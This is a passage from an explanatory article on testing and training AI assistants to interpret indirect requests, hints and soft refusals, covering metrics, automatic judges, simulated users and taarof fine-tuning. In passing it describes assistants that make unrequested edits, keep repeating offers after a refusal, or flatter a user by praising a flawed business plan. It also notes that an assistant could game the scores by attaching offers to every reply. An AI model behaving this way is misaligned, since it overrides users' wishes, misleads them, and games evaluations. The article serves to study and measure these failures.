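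- **Offers repeated after a refusal:** the share of conversations in which the user declines an offer and the assistant makes it again, although nothing has changed.
- **Changes of substance:** the share of needs for which the replies to the direct request and the hint differ in their facts, verdict or risks.

The first two measures have to treat offers the same way. If an offer counted as recovering a request but not as inventing one, an assistant could get full marks on both by adding an offer to every reply. The developer should still record whether the assistant made an edit or only offered one, since an unwanted edit does more harm than an unwanted offer.

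For the third measure, the developer should script the first offer, because an assistant that never offered anything would otherwise score perfectly. The user can then decline with "no", "maybe later", an excuse or a change of subject. The user should accept in some conversations, to catch an assistant that drops every offer.

The fourth measure needs a list of what each reply must contain. For the coffee business, the list would include the 400 subscribers needed to break even and the advice not to sign the lease. Scoring tone separately helps. *Pushback in a Haystack* distinguishes praise, confirmation, indirect pushback and explicit refutation, so a reply that only adds praise doesn't count as changing the verdict.

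A model's replies also vary by chance, so the developer should run each direct request twice. If the two replies differ in substance for 6% of the repeated requests, and for 10% of the pairs that match a direct request with a hint, the wording probably accounts for only about 4 of those 10 percentage points.

### An illustrative result

Suppose a developer tests three assistants on 200 needs in each form, plus 200 matched remarks, and gets these invented results:

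| Assistant | Direct requests recovered | Conventional requests recovered | Hints recovered | Requests invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 96% | 95% | 81% | 9% |
| Literal | 96% | 95% | 4% | 1% |
| Eager | 97% | 97% | 96% | 98% |

The careful assistant recovers 15 points fewer hints than direct requests. If the two samples are treated as independent, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.96 × 0.04 / 200 + 0.81 × 0.19 / 200) ≈ 0.061

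or about 6 points, so the true gap is probably between 9 and 21 points. The samples are really paired, because each need appears in both forms. If the assistant also missed the hint for every need it missed as a direct request, the margin would shrink to about 5 points.

Comparing languages takes many more items. If the 200 needs were divided equally among four languages, the margin for each would be about 12 points. A developer who wants a 6-point margin in every language would have to test about 200 needs in each.

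The eager assistant acts on 98% of the matched remarks, which ask for nothing. In a test without those remarks, it would look the fairest, because it has the smallest gap between direct requests and hints, at 1 point. The average of the share of hints recovered and the share of matched remarks left alone is 86% for the careful assistant, 52% for the literal one and 49% for the eager one.

Real models show a similar pattern. In *Omni Demand Understanding*, Chen, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested models on recorded scenes, some of which contained no request to the assistant. On the audio scenes, ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Lite recovered 78.0% of the important details of real requests but responded to 80.7% of the scenes without a request. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash recovered 66.1% of the details and responded to only 16.0% of the scenes without a request. Seed still had the highest overall score, because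 detecting whether there was a request counted for only 15% of it. The hardest scenes without requests involved speech from a television or speech meant for someone else, which isn't quite the same as a user thinking aloud.

An overall average can also hide the gap between forms. If 5% of requests are hints and the rest are direct, the careful assistant recovers just over 95% of all requests. But a user who hints half the time gets what they want in only 88.5% of cases. The mix of forms also changes over time. Šekrst and Karlić found that the share of imperatives in ChatGPT prompts fell by 6 percentage points between 2023 and 2025, so a test should probably also include fragments such as "intro too long".

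### Classifiers and automatic judges

Reading thousands of replies is expensive, so developers often use programs to score them. A politeness classifier scores tone, so it can pass a reply that is polite but wrong for the situation. The one that Gohari Sadr and colleagues used in the taarof tests passed 84.5% of Llama 3's replies, but only about half that many met Persian norms. In one test, a colleague offers to share their lunch, and the model thanks them warmly and says it would love to try some. The classifier passed this reply, although an Iranian colleague would expect a refusal first.

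A language model can judge whether a reply fits the situation, but its accuracy varies by language. Vij and colleagues compared an automatic judge with human annotators in ten languages. The judge and the annotators disagreed on 18.9% of the labels in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 8.9% in Farsi. In the most common disagreement, the judge accepted a reply because it began with a warning, even though it then gave harmful information. The Farsi figure is uncertain because only one person checked those replies.

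The judge tended to miss Farsi refusals that came late in a reply, and a similar error could distort the fourth measure. Suppose an assistant gives blunt users the verdict first and deferential users the same verdict in the third sentence. If the judge misses 10% of the later verdicts, the assistant will appear to change its substance for deferential users when it has only changed the order.

A judge is more reliable when it is given the custom to check against. Gohari Sadr and colleagues gave GPT-4 the expected behaviour for each scenario, so it only had to compare the reply with that description. GPT-4 agreed with people 94% of the time, but on only 50 replies, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 84% to 98%. Native speakers should check a sample in every language, including enough soft replies to show whether the judge misreads those more often.

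### Simulated users

Developers also use language models to simulate users, but these simulations are a poor substitute for people who differ in directness. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* compared 1,856 conversations with simulated users to 2,124 with real users on tasks such as planning a trip or choosing a gift.

| | Simulated users | Real users |
|---|---|---|
| Polite | 99.8% | 4.7% |
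| Gave only positive feedback | 99.6% | 25.1% |
| Promised to follow the advice | 95.6% | 13.6% |
| Average length per turn, in tokens (words or parts of words) | 178 | 37 |

A simulated user who promises to follow nearly all advice will seldom give a soft refusal. An assistant could therefore pass thousands of simulated conversations without showing whether it can accept "maybe later" as a refusal.

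Simulated users can also make an assistant look more capable than it is. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave the same customer-service tasks to 451 people and 31 simulators. The assistant succeeded in 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators, which tended to provide all the details at once and stay calm when the assistant made mistakes. Telling one simulator, GPT-5 Mini, to behave more like the people they had observed improved some of its habits but lowered its overall similarity to people from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

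The error also differs between groups of users. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared an assistant's success with simulated users to its success with real ones. The average difference was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A comparison of groups based on simulated users could therefore miss a real difference between them.

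Simulators do better when they have a realistic person to imitate. *SimulatorArena* (2025) reports that when simulators were given a user's background and message style, their ratings of assistants had a correlation of about 0.7 with people's ratings. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the assistants rank the same. For indirect requests, the people completing those tasks should include some who habitually hint.

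### Training on taarof

Gohari Sadr and colleagues also tried to teach taarof to a small model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. They used 345 of their scenarios for training and kept 105 for testing. For the training scenarios they collected 532 replies, each labelled appropriate or inappropriate, and compared two methods.

Supervised fine-tuning gives the model a scenario with a good reply and trains it to make each word of that reply more likely. If the scenario is a taxi driver saying "Be my guest this time", the model learns to produce something like "I couldn't possibly, let me pay." This training doesn't show the model what is wrong with replying "That's very kind, thank you!"

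Direct preference optimisation uses both replies. Let *a* be the good reply and *b* the bad one, π the probability the model now gives a reply, and π<sub>0</sub> the probability it gave before training. Training reduces the loss

−log σ(β [log(π(*a*) / π<sub>0</sub>(*a*)) − log(π(*b*) / π<sub>0</sub>(*b*))])

where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the comparison with the original model counts. The loss falls when the good reply gains probability relative to the bad one. For example, if the good reply becomes twice as likely and the bad one half as likely, the expression in square brackets rises from 0 to log 4, or about 1.39. With β at 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.63.

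The table shows the share of replies that met the custom before and after training.

| Scenarios | Before | After fine-tuning | Before | After preference optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, taarof expected | 39.4% | 93.5% | 39.4% | 68.4% |
| Test, taarof expected | 37.2% | 59.0% | 37.2% | 79.5% |
| Training, taarof not expected | 86.6% | 98.2% | 86.6% | 85.7% |
| Test, taarof not expected | 63.0% | 77.8% | 63.0% | 70.4% |

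The fine-tuned model showed clear signs of overfitting, which means learning the training examples too closely to handle new ones well. Where taarof was expected, it scored 93.5% on scenarios it had trained on but only 59.0% on new ones. Putting 12 examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning gave a score of 57.6%.

Preference optimisation did much better on the new scenarios and came close to the native speakers' 81.8%. But the test was small. Its 105 scenarios were variations on only 35 originals, and the improvement from 63.0% to 70.4% amounts to two more correct replies. GPT-4 also wrote some of the training replies and judged the results, so the model may have partly learned what GPT-4 accepts.

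A model could get a perfect score without learning anything beyond taarof. Gohari Sadr and colleagues didn't test whether the training helped with other customs. It could also do harm elsewhere, because taarof is appropriate in most of the scenarios and a model trained on them may come to expect hidden meanings.

Following some of these customs would make an assistant less honest. In one scenario, a friend asks what the model thinks of a sandwich they made, and the model replies that it is a bit too plain. Gohari Sadr and colleagues list this reply as a failure because it states the truth too directly. An assistant that learned to avoid such replies might tell the coffee seller that the business plan looks good even if it had flaws.

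To train an assistant on indirect requests, a developer could use the matched remarks in pairs. If a user says "The introduction feels a bit long" about a report that is over its length limit, the preferred reply is a shorter version, and the rejected one merely agrees. If the user has already submitted the report, the preference is reversed. The model then can't succeed by always acting or never acting. To check for overfitting, the developer should keep some languages and kinds of task out of the training, and run all four measures before and after training.

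### Whose reading counts

To train or test an assistant, someone has to decide which reading of a request is right, and people often disagree. In *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026), different raters sometimes gave the same Arabic reply the lowest and highest scores for cultural appropriateness. A few of these disagreements were mistakes, where a rater's score contradicted their own explanation. Most of the 50 worst disagreements had recurring causes, so averaging the scores would discard information. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) has similar examples for politeness, including an email in capital letters about missing forms that at least one rater aged 50 or over considered very polite.

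Raters' backgrounds don't always matter so much. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) had ten people judge each of its everyday situations and found similar preferences across the nationalities, ages and genders it recorded. But those judgments were about how to behave, and background can matter far more when raters need to know a particular custom. Where taarof was expected, non-Iranians gave the right response only about half as often as native speakers, so a rating team without native speakers would probably have marked many correct replies as wrong.

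The person who wrote the message is the best authority for the first two measures, because whether it was a request depends on what they meant. Other readers can show how clear the message was. If six out of ten take a remark as a request, the developer should train the model to give that reading a probability of about 0.6. Labelling the remark a request by majority vote would teach the model to be overconfident.

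Raters who judge politeness and pressure should resemble the users, because both qualities depend on how a message affects its reader. *Culturally-Aware Conversations* (2025) asked people to choose the most suitable reply for the culture they grew up in, which is better than asking them to guess about someone else's. Nationality is still only a rough guide to directness, so a developer could also give raters Holtgraves's questionnaire about how often they hint and look for hints. If all the habitual hinters found a reply rude and all the direct speakers found it fine, the average would be a middling rating that nobody gave. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on such disagreements, lists several datasets that record who the raters were, which lets developers look for such splits.

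### Settings and memory

An assistant can interpret the same request differently for users who want different things. Gohari Sadr and colleagues recommend letting users control how a system adapts to them, so that it doesn't have to guess from their background. For example, a document editor could have a setting called "When I point out a problem", with three choices: "Fix it", "Show me a version" and "Just discuss it". "Show me a version" would be a sensible default, since it does little harm to anyone. The setting should cover only changes the user can undo.

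Many people never open a settings page, and someone who dislikes stating wishes outright may not want to fill in a form about them. The assistant could mention the setting after the user's first correction, when its purpose is obvious. If the user writes "I only said it was long. Please put it back", the assistant can restore the text and add, "There's a setting that makes me discuss problems before I change anything", which the user doesn't have to answer.

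An assistant with memory can learn some of a user's preferences about indirect requests without a form, provided it uses what it stores. A developer can test this by having a user correct the assistant twice and then make a similar remark in a new conversation. The assistant should treat that remark as the user asked, but it should not apply the correction to a different kind of task. The developer should also delete the stored preference and repeat the test to check that the assistant stops applying it, since users may change their minds.
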